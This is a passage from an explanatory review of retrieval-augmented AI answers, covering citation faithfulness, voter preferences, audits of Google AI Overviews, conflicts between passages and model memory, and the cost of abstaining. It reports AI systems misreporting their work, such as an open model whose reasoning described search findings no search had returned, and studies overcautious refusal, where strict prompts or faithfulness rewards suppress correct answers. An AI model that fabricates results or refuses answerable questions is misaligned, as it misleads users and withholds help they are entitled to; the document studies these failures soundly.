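Worledge and colleagues ran a more direct test of the effect of copying by rewriting the same quoted answer in different styles. Their annotators rated seven systems' answers to 480 questions. They judged utility with the citation markers removed, so the presence of citations could not influence them.

Much of the improvement came while the answers were still faithful. For medical questions and questions that required several facts, paraphrasing the quotations made almost no difference to utility. Utility rose at the next step, the entailed answer, which could drop details and draw conclusions. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers described both films and both directors without answering the question. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities. Explanations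 for a third-grader, however, improved with each step away from quotation.

Citations also stayed accurate when the model worked from chosen quotes, with 95% to 100% of them supporting at least one claim in their sentence, even in the freest style. The share of sentences with full support fell much further once the model could add its own claims, to 43.4% when GPT-4 answered without sources and another program looked for citations afterwards, and to 15.0% for Google Gemini in 2024. Yet Gemini's answers were only about as useful as the entailed ones.

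Rewording the source makes an answer slower to check. Annotators took over 40% longer to verify even a plain paraphrase than to verify a quotation.

The reported rise of up to 200% in utility calls for some caution, because annotators rated utility from 1 to 3, and the average could rise that much only if every rating went from 1 to 3. The percentage presumably comes from a rescaled score, and the order of the styles is more informative than the size of the gap.

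People's preferences also depend on the stakes, which a single average would hide. In a survey of 200 people, Worledge and colleagues found that users preferred search engines to language models that didn't cite sources for high-stakes questions, but preferred the models for research-heavy tasks with lower stakes. They valued search engines for their range of sources and for letting them see where information came from.

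### Do voters notice whether a citation supports the claim?

Citations change the comparison, because readers can see them without checking them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from the public on pairs of answers from AI search systems. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · (z_A − z_B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

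Here θ is the general strength of the system that wrote each answer, and z is a normalised feature of the answer, such as its number of citations. The coefficient γ is positive if voters tend to choose answers with more of that feature.

For about 800 conversations, a language model read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so one extra unit of either kind raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57% if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

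Voters gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. This correlation doesn't prove that the citations caused the votes. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim also went only slightly beyond its source, and a voter might reasonably have liked such an answer. But experimental evidence points in the same direction. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that links and citations increased trust in AI search results in a large experiment, even when they were wrong or invented.

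Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to vote between pairs of answers to scientific questions. Both models in a pair worked from the same retrieved papers, so the voters were comparing how the models used them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one whose sources were more diverse by one standard deviation was 1.8 points more likely to win.

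Hou and colleagues found, in a smaller collection of 169 expert comparisons, that answers did worse when their citations didn't match their own reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. Experts therefore notice some citation faults. But Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results don't contradict *Search Arena* on that point.

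Hiding citations gives a cleaner test of whether people value the sourced content itself. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat setting, showing no inline citations for either version. Of 544 votes, 143 favoured the version with search, 156 favoured the one without, and 245 were ties. For factual lookups, though, voters significantly preferred the version with search. People apparently value retrieved information when a question depends on specific facts, even without visible citations.

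### How often readers check

Readers usually don't look at citations, so they can't correct for bad ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people the citations were relevant webpages, and for others they were random ones from earlier participants' questions.

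Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to have produced most of the effect.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their evidence is thin. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, a net gain of about 0.13. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked, and they found no significant difference. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

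Participants checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. Checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so people probably read the source for an even smaller share of answers. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, so checking was not limited to a few suspicious people. They tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt had prompted them to look.

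More recent evidence from a small study is similar. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, which gave them a good reason to consult the references. Even so, the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references were about 22% and 12%, both with ChatGPT. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references.

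In ordinary web searches, people also click less when they get a written answer. *The Rise of AI Search* cites a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, in which users clicked a conventional result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Fewer people therefore see the pages behind the answer, though this isn't necessarily a problem, since a good summary may leave nothing to look up.

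### Preference is a proxy too

A vote records how helpful an answer seems when someone reads it, so it is a proxy for helpfulness, just as a faithfulness score is. Readers can see qualities such as clarity, tone and whether the answer addresses the question, so votes measure these fairly well. They are a poor measure of anything readers would have to look up, including whether a source supports a claim and whether the answer leaves out something important. Specialists, such as physicians grading medical answers, can judge some of this from their own knowledge, but most voters can't.

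When few readers check citations, an answer with an irrelevant citation can win most of the votes even if everyone who checks votes against it. Suppose such an answer wins 57% of the votes from readers who don't check, and one reader in ten checks and always votes against it. The answer still wins 0.9 × 57%, or about 51%, of all votes, so a developer who followed the votes would keep the citation.

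The same problem affects additions from model memory. When voters prefer an answer that goes beyond its passages, the extra content may have helped them, like the advice about vinegar for cloudy glasses, or it may be wrong in a way they didn't notice. We can't tell which from the vote. A vote for a more faithful answer is just as ambiguous, because the voter may have liked the citations without caring what they supported.

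Preference data can therefore show how readers like to receive information from sources. For example, readers preferred synthesis to strings of quotations, and this finding is fairly convincing because the answers in that experiment shared the same quotes. But votes alone can't show how much real helpfulness is lost when answers become more faithful. Measuring that also requires checking whether the preferred answers were correct and complete.

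Votes are noisy as well. When experts judged 100 of the *Search Arena* comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because only the person who asked knows exactly what they wanted. Longer sessions with fewer people can reveal reasons that votes don't record. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 people using AI answer engines and traditional search, and identified 16 limitations of the answer engines. Automated tests of three products then found frequent invented claims and inaccurate citations.

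To save money, many developers replace human voters with language models, which adds another proxy on top of the first. In *SciArena*, Zhao and colleagues found that the best AI judge they tested, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. Hou and colleagues tested four other AI judges, none of which could open the cited sources. Unlike the human experts, these judges didn't strongly penalize citations that failed to match the reference list.

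All four judges did become less likely to choose an answer when the researchers scrambled the words in its references' titles or changed their publication years. But false years in the past put the judges off more than years in the future, which no real publication could have. That is hard to explain if the judges were working out whether the references were genuine.

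## Is a faithful answer also a correct and complete one?

Some of the best evidence on how often well-supported answers are wrong or incomplete comes from health questions where physicians had already specified what a good answer should contain.

### Health answers from Google

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 such questions over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' grading criteria. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. AI Overviews are short answers, usually with citations, that Google's Gemini model writes and Google shows above the ordinary search results. The collected Overviews averaged 283 words, and those with citations cited an average of 8.5 sources.

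The researchers measured support with HallOumi, an openly available checker. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, because Google attaches citations at that level, and compared it only with the pages cited for it. A statement passed if those pages supported at least half of its factual sentences. Of the 12,175 statements they could check, 47.1% passed.

The checker turned out to be too strict. Two people judged 100 of the statements by hand. HallOumi accepted only 76.1% of those they considered supported, and rejected 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues used these two rates to correct the raw figure:

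corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

They therefore estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on just 100 hand-checked statements. The estimate also excludes factual statements that Google did not cite a source for, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the Overviews.

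GPT-4.1 then graded each Overview against the physicians' criteria, typically 12 per question. One criterion awards seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another deducts eight points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. An Overview's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and incorrect statements for 11%. The completeness standard is somewhat harsh, because HealthBench was designed for chatbot replies, which are slightly longer than Overviews.

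Some of the errors were serious. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. At least one such claim appeared in 22.2% of the Overviews for these questions.

### Why support and quality were unrelated

An Overview's support rate, which measures how well the cited pages supported it, was almost unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the rankings match exactly. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

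Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so following them does not improve an answer.
- Gemini may answer mainly from memory, so the pages have little influence on what it writes.
- The system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it.

Their data can't separate these. That would take a comparison of Gemini's health advice with and without retrieval.

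Another likely reason is that the support rate doesn't count omissions, while the physicians' criteria mostly penalised them. Even on the accuracy score, 89% of the lost points were for missing content. The result is therefore good evidence that well-supported answers are no more complete than others, but much weaker evidence about whether a supported statement is more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

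Measurement error also pushes a correlation towards zero. The checker disagreed with people on about one statement in five, and it could check only about four statements in each Overview. But this error is unlikely to have obscured a strong relationship. The 95% interval for the correlation ends at 0.05, so even if error had halved the correlation, the true value would be at most about 0.10.

HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of up to 44 words. The correlation there was 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12. This is statistically distinguishable from zero but too weak for anyone to pick out the better health answers by their support rates.

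### Why audits of one product disagree

A larger audit of the same product a few months earlier had found far better support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They split these into single claims, checked 98,020 of them, and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

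The two audits differed in nearly every choice that affects the result.

| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health questions, median 31 words | Trending searches; over half the Overviews were about sport or entertainment |
| Unit | A paragraph or bullet point | A single claim |
| Evidence | Pages cited for that statement | All pages cited in the Overview |
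| Checker | HallOumi | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Counts as supported | At least half the factual sentences pass | Clear or vague support |
| Supported | 56.7% after correction | 89.0% |

Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap. A page that confirms who won an Oscar is easier to find than one that covers a patient's particular combination of symptoms and drugs. But among the health questions, difficulty made only a modest difference. The uncorrected support rate was 52.2% for questions with the fewest grading criteria and 46.3% for those with the most. The subject alone doesn't explain the gap either, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their health Overviews. However, they had only 74 of these, all from trending searches.

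The choice of checker also affects the result. Correcting HallOumi's errors raised the first audit's figure by almost ten points. But even the top of the corrected interval, 68.6%, is well below 89.0%, so HallOumi's known strictness can't explain the whole difference. When two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each of its five labels, they found only two errors, both of which overstated how well the pages supported a claim.

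The definition of support may matter most. Suppose an Overview makes four statements, and each appears on one of the pages the Overview cites, but Google has attached the wrong page to two of them. Agnoli and colleagues would count two of the four as supported, and Xu and colleagues would count all four. The second audit also counted a claim as supported when a page backed it only in less specific terms, which added 4.4 points to its total.

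Xu and colleagues made the second audit stricter by not collecting the text of social media or video pages, so any claim that only such a page supported counted as unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused a similar problem because the pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. This helps explain why only 48.2% of claims in the climate category passed.

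The lower figure is more relevant to a reader who clicks on a citation expecting that page to confirm the statement it is attached to. The higher figure better indicates how much of an Overview has no basis in any of its sources. Neither is an accuracy rate, which Agnoli and colleagues measured separately and Xu and colleagues did not measure.

Better sources would not obviously solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to how well the sites supported the claims. In the health audit, Overviews scored slightly higher when their pages named a qualified author or came from a recognised institution, with a correlation of 0.10.

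### When the passage is wrong and the model knows better

The health audit can't show whether Gemini used its sources, but researchers can test this in controlled experiments by changing a passage and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, did this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. They first asked six models each question without any documents, to learn what the models would answer from memory. Then they supplied a document containing the answer, sometimes unchanged and sometimes with the answer altered. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from plausible to comical, such as "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface" for "Bob Green".

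When a model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models tested. These models are from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but they show that two leading models of the same period could behave very differently. The opposite mistake was rare. When the document was right and memory was wrong, the models kept their wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases.

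The models followed a wrong document less often when it was further from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg and rejected one that gave 300 mg. This tendency offers some protection against absurd errors but very little against believable ones, which may be more dangerous in medicine.

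Models also switched to the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own. Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction. They ran each question with and without the document, put the two confidence scores on a common scale, and kept the answer with the higher score. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where either its memory or the document was right, but the rate at which it overruled a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

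The experiment contained far more wrong documents than a normal collection would, so these error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also gave the models only one document at a time. When the researchers added four related documents, GPT-4o followed the wrong one in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% in the same test with a single document. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. Models readily accepted coherent evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, but if some of the evidence agreed with their training, they tended to follow that part.

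### What happens when developers strengthen memory

If models give up correct knowledge too easily, several methods can make them rely on it more without adding new knowledge. Some compare the model's word probabilities with those of a weaker model, or with those from its own earlier layers, and favour words that are relatively more likely in the full model. Others shift the model's internal activations in a direction associated with true statements.

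*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods for improving factuality on two Llama 2 models. One of them, TruthX, raised the smaller model's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 37.6% to 54.2%. The gains from the other methods were less consistent.

The researchers then put altered facts into the prompt and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, they stated that Stan Lee created a wrestling programme and that the official language of the United States is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the programme creator's spouse is a citizen, and the expected answer was German.

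All five methods made the models less faithful. Bi and colleagues report that faithfulness fell by as much as 69.7% relative to the starting score. The largest relative fall in their main results is 67.9%, where TruthX cut the share of expected answers from 82.5% to 26.5%.

Most people would want a model to reject a passage saying that Americans officially speak German, so this result doesn't mean that the model lost two-thirds of its usefulness. But these methods increase resistance to passages in general, including those that give a new price or a corrected dose.

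### The case for letting the passages win

Many researchers conclude that a model should prioritise the retrieved passages. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrieval is meant to supply knowledge the model lacks, so a model that overrules its passages in favour of older knowledge defeats that purpose.

The ClashEval figures support following the retrieved document by default. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with an unaltered document. If a share e of the documents were wrong and the model always followed them, it would be right about 0.941 × (1 − e) of the time. That is better than memory alone until about half of the documents are wrong, and few collections have that many wrong documents.

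However, simply forcing a model to follow its passages can make it misread them more often. Zhang and colleagues studied questions where the passages contradicted the model's memory, and separated errors where the model ignored the passages from errors where it used them but took the wrong answer from them. Earlier methods reduced the first kind and increased the second by about as much. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a method that adjusts word probabilities cut the first kind from 16.4% to 9.0% of answers but raised the second from 7.1% to 16.4%, so the combined error rate rose slightly. The researchers' explanation is that suppressing a model's knowledge also weakens its ability to understand what it reads.

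Their own method, FaithfulRAG, uses the model's memory to help it read the passages:

1. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question, writes a short text about it from memory, and extracts individual facts from that text.
2. Software splits the passages into chunks and selects those closest in meaning to these facts. The selected chunks are where the passages are most likely to agree or conflict with memory.
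3. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether it is reliable and complete. If it isn't, the model brings in more of the original passages and reasons its way to a final answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, FaithfulRAG raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on four sets of questions with conflicting or irrelevant passages. It reduced both kinds of error and did not harm accuracy when there was no conflict. On one such set, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.6%.

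On the questions with conflicts, the expected answer appears to be the one in the altered passage, because the models scored only 4% to 20% when they answered those questions without passages. High accuracy therefore shows that a model correctly interpreted and followed a passage that conflicted with its own answer, not that the answer it gave was true.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces a related method, ProbeRAG, which goes further by looking for conflict inside the model. The paper found that a model's internal activations differ depending on whether a statement agrees with its memory or contradicts it. ProbeRAG uses a small classifier trained to detect this difference. It splits the passages into single statements, discards irrelevant ones and marks those that the classifier flags as conflicting. It also trains the language model to pay more attention to the marked statements.

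This made models much more likely to follow altered passages. On one set of single-step questions, the share of exact matches with the expected answer rose from 49.0% with plain RAG to 91.7%. FaithfulRAG reached 65.2% in the same comparison. On another set, FaithEval, it scored 49.1%, below plain RAG's 53.1%, so its advantage depends partly on how researchers score the answers.

ProbeRAG also shows the risk of this position most clearly, because it gives extra weight to statements because they contradict what the model learned in training. This helps the model follow a company's new travel policy, but it can also lead the model to repeat the forum joke about glue on pizza as advice.

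### The case for letting the user's intent decide

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) rejects any fixed order of priority between faithfulness and correctness. Someone who asks what a contract says about cancellation wants the contract's answer, even if the clause is unusual, but someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the true figure, even if the retrieved page gives a different one.

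Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, works while the model is choosing each word. It compares three sets of word probabilities:

- p_user, from the original prompt with the question, the passages and the user's instruction;
- p_ctx, from a prompt that tells the model to follow the most relevant part of the passages;
- p_mem, from prompts that ask the question without any passages.

It then adjusts the probability of each possible next word v:

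p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) · (p_ctx(v) / p_mem(v))^λ

A positive λ moves the answer towards the passages, a negative λ moves it towards memory, and zero changes nothing. Suppose a page misprints a 30 mg dose as 300 mg. For simplicity, we assume these are the only two possible answers.

| | "300" | "30" |
|---|---|---|
| p_user | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p_ctx | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| p_mem | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| p_final with λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
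| p_final with λ = −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The user's instruction sets the starting point for λ. In strict mode, where the user asks for an answer based only on the passages, the method starts with a 90% preference for them. In truth mode, where the user wants the correct answer even if the passages are misleading, it starts at 30%. The method then shifts the balance towards whichever source produces more confident predictions. It shifts less if the passage gives little support for its answer, or if three differently worded memory prompts produce different answers. If the passages and memory agree, the method does not change the probabilities.

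As a shortcut, the method uses the answer from memory if memory favours it at least three times as strongly as it favours the passages' answer, the memory prompts mostly agree, and the user's full prompt does not favour the passages' answer.

Jin and colleagues tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on six sets of short factual questions. The passages supported the correct answer in three sets and were misleading in the other three. The table shows average results for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in truth mode.

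| Version | Passages right | Passages misleading |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 44.7% | 81.8% |
| Plain RAG | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | 81.4% | 73.9% |

In the second row, plain RAG received the same instruction to be sceptical of the passages. The model had learned most of the answers in training, but telling it to put the truth first was not enough to make it use them. Intent-Guided Decoding recovered most of the answers that plain RAG lost. Its largest gain on any set was 65.4 points, from 10.0% to 75.4%, with Qwen3-32B.

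On questions with sound passages, truth mode cost between 0.6 and 7.2 points, depending on the model and the set. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the passages mislead. For a method that loses a points when they are right and gains b points when they are wrong, the break-even share of misleading passages is

e = a / (a + b)

The break-even point for Qwen2.5-14B is 4.8 / (4.8 + 43.9), or about 10%, and it ranges from about 5% to 15% across the five models. A well-kept technical manual is probably below that level, and the open web may be above it for some topics. The true break-even point is likely higher for specialist subjects, because the misleading passages in these tests were about facts the models often knew.

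In strict mode, the method made models more likely to follow the passage they were given. Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered passage's answer to 81.0% of the questions in one set, compared with 63.0% under plain RAG. On questions with sound passages, scores fell by at most 3.4 points.

The main weakness is that the researchers stated the user's intent in the prompt. Real users rarely explain whether they want to know what is written in a document or what is true, and often assume the two are the same. A system would have to infer the intent from the question, and these tests didn't measure how well it could. The method also requires more computation because it runs the model on five prompts for each answer, and it has so far been tried only on short answers.

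Even so, intent seems the better principle. Under both positions, the model should follow the passages when someone asks what a document contains. They differ only over questions about the world, where a rule of always following the passages would make the model repeat false claims that it could have recognised as false. A developer can often settle the intent in advance. An assistant for a company's own policies can run in strict mode all the time, while a general health assistant has more reason to check its passages against the model's own knowledge.

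Across the misleading passages in truth mode, plain RAG repeated the false answer 57.9% of the time and gave the true one 25.8% of the time. Intent-Guided Decoding repeated the false answer 22.5% of the time and gave the true one 58.3% of the time. A faithfulness score that compared the answers only with the passages would still rank plain RAG higher.

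## When the sources lack the answer, what does refusing cost?

When the retrieved passages don't answer the question, the system can answer from the model's memory or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining spares the user a wrong answer but also withholds any right answer the model would have given. A false refusal, where the system declines a question that its passages do answer, also leaves a good source unused.

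### When a guess is worth making

Whether to answer depends on the chance of being right and on the stakes. Let b be the value of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and r the value of a refusal. An answer that has a chance p of being right has the expected value

p · b − (1 − p) · c

and the system should give it when this is more than r. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > (c + r) / (b + c)

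With b = 1 and r = 0, the threshold is 0 if errors carry no penalty (c = 0), 0.5 if the penalty equals the value of a right answer (c = 1), and 0.8 if it is four times that value (c = 4).

Suppose the customer wants to return a lamp and the shop's policy doesn't mention the cost of postage. Free returns are common, so suppose also that "postage is free" has a 70% chance of being right. The system should answer if c = 1. If the customer were returning a wardrobe, a wrong answer could be expensive, so c might be 4, and the system should decline.

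The threshold also depends on the value of a refusal. A refusal that gives the phone number of the returns department might be worth half as much as a right answer. With r = 0.5 and c = 1, the threshold rises to 0.75, so the system should decline the question about the lamp as well. A refusal can do harm, for example if the customer takes it to mean that the shop doesn't accept returns. With r = −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25.

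Most tests of language models set both c and r to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". It also proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, however unsure the model is. Developers who select models by these scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still can't lose points when the search finds nothing.

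Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If c = t/(1 − t), the threshold above equals t. A target of 0.8 means a deduction of 4 points, and a target of 0.9 means a deduction of 9. They want the target to be explicit so that a single model can be the best at every target. If the penalty were hidden, developers would have to guess how cautious their model should be.

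A faithfulness score can create the opposite incentive. If an evaluator counts every refusal as perfectly faithful, r equals b and the threshold is 1. The system then scores best by declining whenever it is not certain that the checker will accept its answer.

### A search tool that can report a miss

Models tend to abstain less when they are given retrieved passages. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval is supposed to help models answer more questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes a model more confident, whether or not the text helps.

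Ordinary search tools make this worse because they return the closest matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what models do if the tool can report that it found nothing:

1. They took 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles.
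2. They ran each question with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and again after deleting the articles that supported the answer and any other passage containing it.
3. In the runs with deleted passages, the tool returned either its usual closest matches or a short message that it had found no reliable results. The models could search up to eight times.

In the runs with deletions, none of the passages the models saw contained the answer, so any right answer came from memory. With the ordinary tool, the researchers also tried prompting the models to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence.

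The open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B mostly complied with the tool's message, as did Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't. The table gives averages over both sets of unanswerable questions. The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without a final answer.

| Models | Condition | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary search | 24.4% | 64.5% | 6.8% |
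| | Instruction in the prompt | 32.3% | 59.3% | 4.9% |
| | Tool reports a miss | 83.7% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 | Ordinary search | 1.4% | 46.3% | 36.6% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 17.3% | 41.2% | 27.0% |
| | Tool reports a miss | 3.2% | 43.4% | 39.0% |

For the three models that complied, the message removed 54 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about three right ones, because the models could answer few of the questions correctly. The average includes a weak result for Haiku, which abstained on just 34.2% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items after the message.

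The wording made a large difference. On average, the same three models abstained about 79% of the time when they received a bare error code or an empty list. Adding a short explanation raised this to 83.7%, and also suggesting a different query or the answer "unknown" raised it to 92.5%. With that suggestion, Haiku's rate on Natural Questions doubled to 69.6%. When the models received the usual passages after a warning that the results might be irrelevant, they abstained only 29.2% of the time, so developers can't expect much from attaching a warning to weak passages.

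Search-R1, an open model, almost never abstained under any wording. Its developers had trained it to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference, so it never got a reward for answering "unknown". Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive. A faithfulness reward can cause the opposite problem by teaching a model to refuse too often. After the tool reported a miss, Search-R1 searched more and then answered anyway, and about 94% of its answers were wrong. In 72% of those cases, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

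### Right answers without a source

When the index could not answer a question, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. They were right on about 39% of these questions, and those correct answers are useful even though they are unfaithful to the sources.

However, slightly more of the answers were wrong than right. Compared with always abstaining, answering gained 39.0 − 43.4 · c points per 100 questions, where c is the number of points lost for each wrong answer. This is positive only if c is below about 0.9. Such a low penalty may be acceptable for trivia, but not for questions about medicines. The true break-even point is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers scored answers by matching text, which they found marked some right answers as wrong.

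The instruction in the prompt shows how refusing can remove more right answers than wrong ones. It made these two models abstain about 16 percentage points more often, but right answers fell by almost 10 points and wrong answers by only 5. Nearly all the answers it suppressed for Opus 5.5 on Natural Questions were right, as right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2% and wrong ones from 52.9% to 50.6%.

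This is less surprising given the instruction, which was to abstain whenever the search results lacked evidence, not whenever the models were unsure. The search results lacked evidence for every question in the test. A rule based only on that evidence can therefore remove good answers and leave bad ones in place.

### The price of an imperfect detector

In those experiments the tool reported a miss only when the researchers had deleted the answer. A real tool would have to detect a miss for itself, and would sometimes be wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues tested several detectors:

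- a small statistical model that looks only at the scores of the search results;
- a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a passage together and rates how well they match;
- a strict language-model judge that discards unsuitable passages and reports a miss if none is left.

The table shows their results on Natural Questions with Qwen3-8B. The last two columns apply the rates to an invented mix of 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions.

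| Detector | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Right refusals (of 20) | False refusals (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search scores | 16.0% | 5.4% | 3 | 4 |
| Cross-encoder, cautious setting | 25.7% | 4.3% | 5 | 3 |
| Cross-encoder, looser setting | 46.3% | 8.2% | 9 | 7 |
| Language-model judge | 61.1% | 28.4% | 12 | 23 |

The judge catches the most unanswerable questions, but about two-thirds of its refusals in this mix are false. If a detector refuses a share R of unanswerable questions and a share F of answerable ones, its right refusals outnumber its false ones only when the share of unanswerable questions is above

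F / (R + F)

This is 0.284 / (0.611 + 0.284), or about 32%, for the judge and about 15% for the looser cross-encoder. So a detector that suits a small, patchy collection could do more harm than good in a well-stocked one.

A false refusal doesn't always prevent a right answer, though. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions was 31.5% without a detector and 30.4% with the judge, so in the mix above the 23 false refusals would lose about one right answer, because the model would have answered most of those questions wrongly anyway. The test also counted a question as answerable if the answer was among the top 20 search results, but the tool returned only five, so some of the "false" refusals were probably correct given the passages the model would have received.

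Better models have more correct answers to lose. With the same judge, Haiku 4.5's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%, and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones rose from 40.7% to 57.3%. In the same mix of 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, that is about seven fewer correct answers and three more abstentions on the unanswerable ones.

### How cautious should a system be?

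Developers usually control refusals through the prompt, and the effect of a stricter prompt is easy to misjudge. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) present UAEval4RAG, software that writes unanswerable requests for any document collection. Each request omits essential details, rests on a false assumption, concerns something outside the collection, makes no sense, is harmful, or requires a format the system can't handle, such as a photo. A language model then judges whether each response is acceptable. Asking the user to clarify a vague question counts as acceptable.

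They compared three prompts on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

| Prompt | Answerable: answered | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Stricter | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Strictest | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

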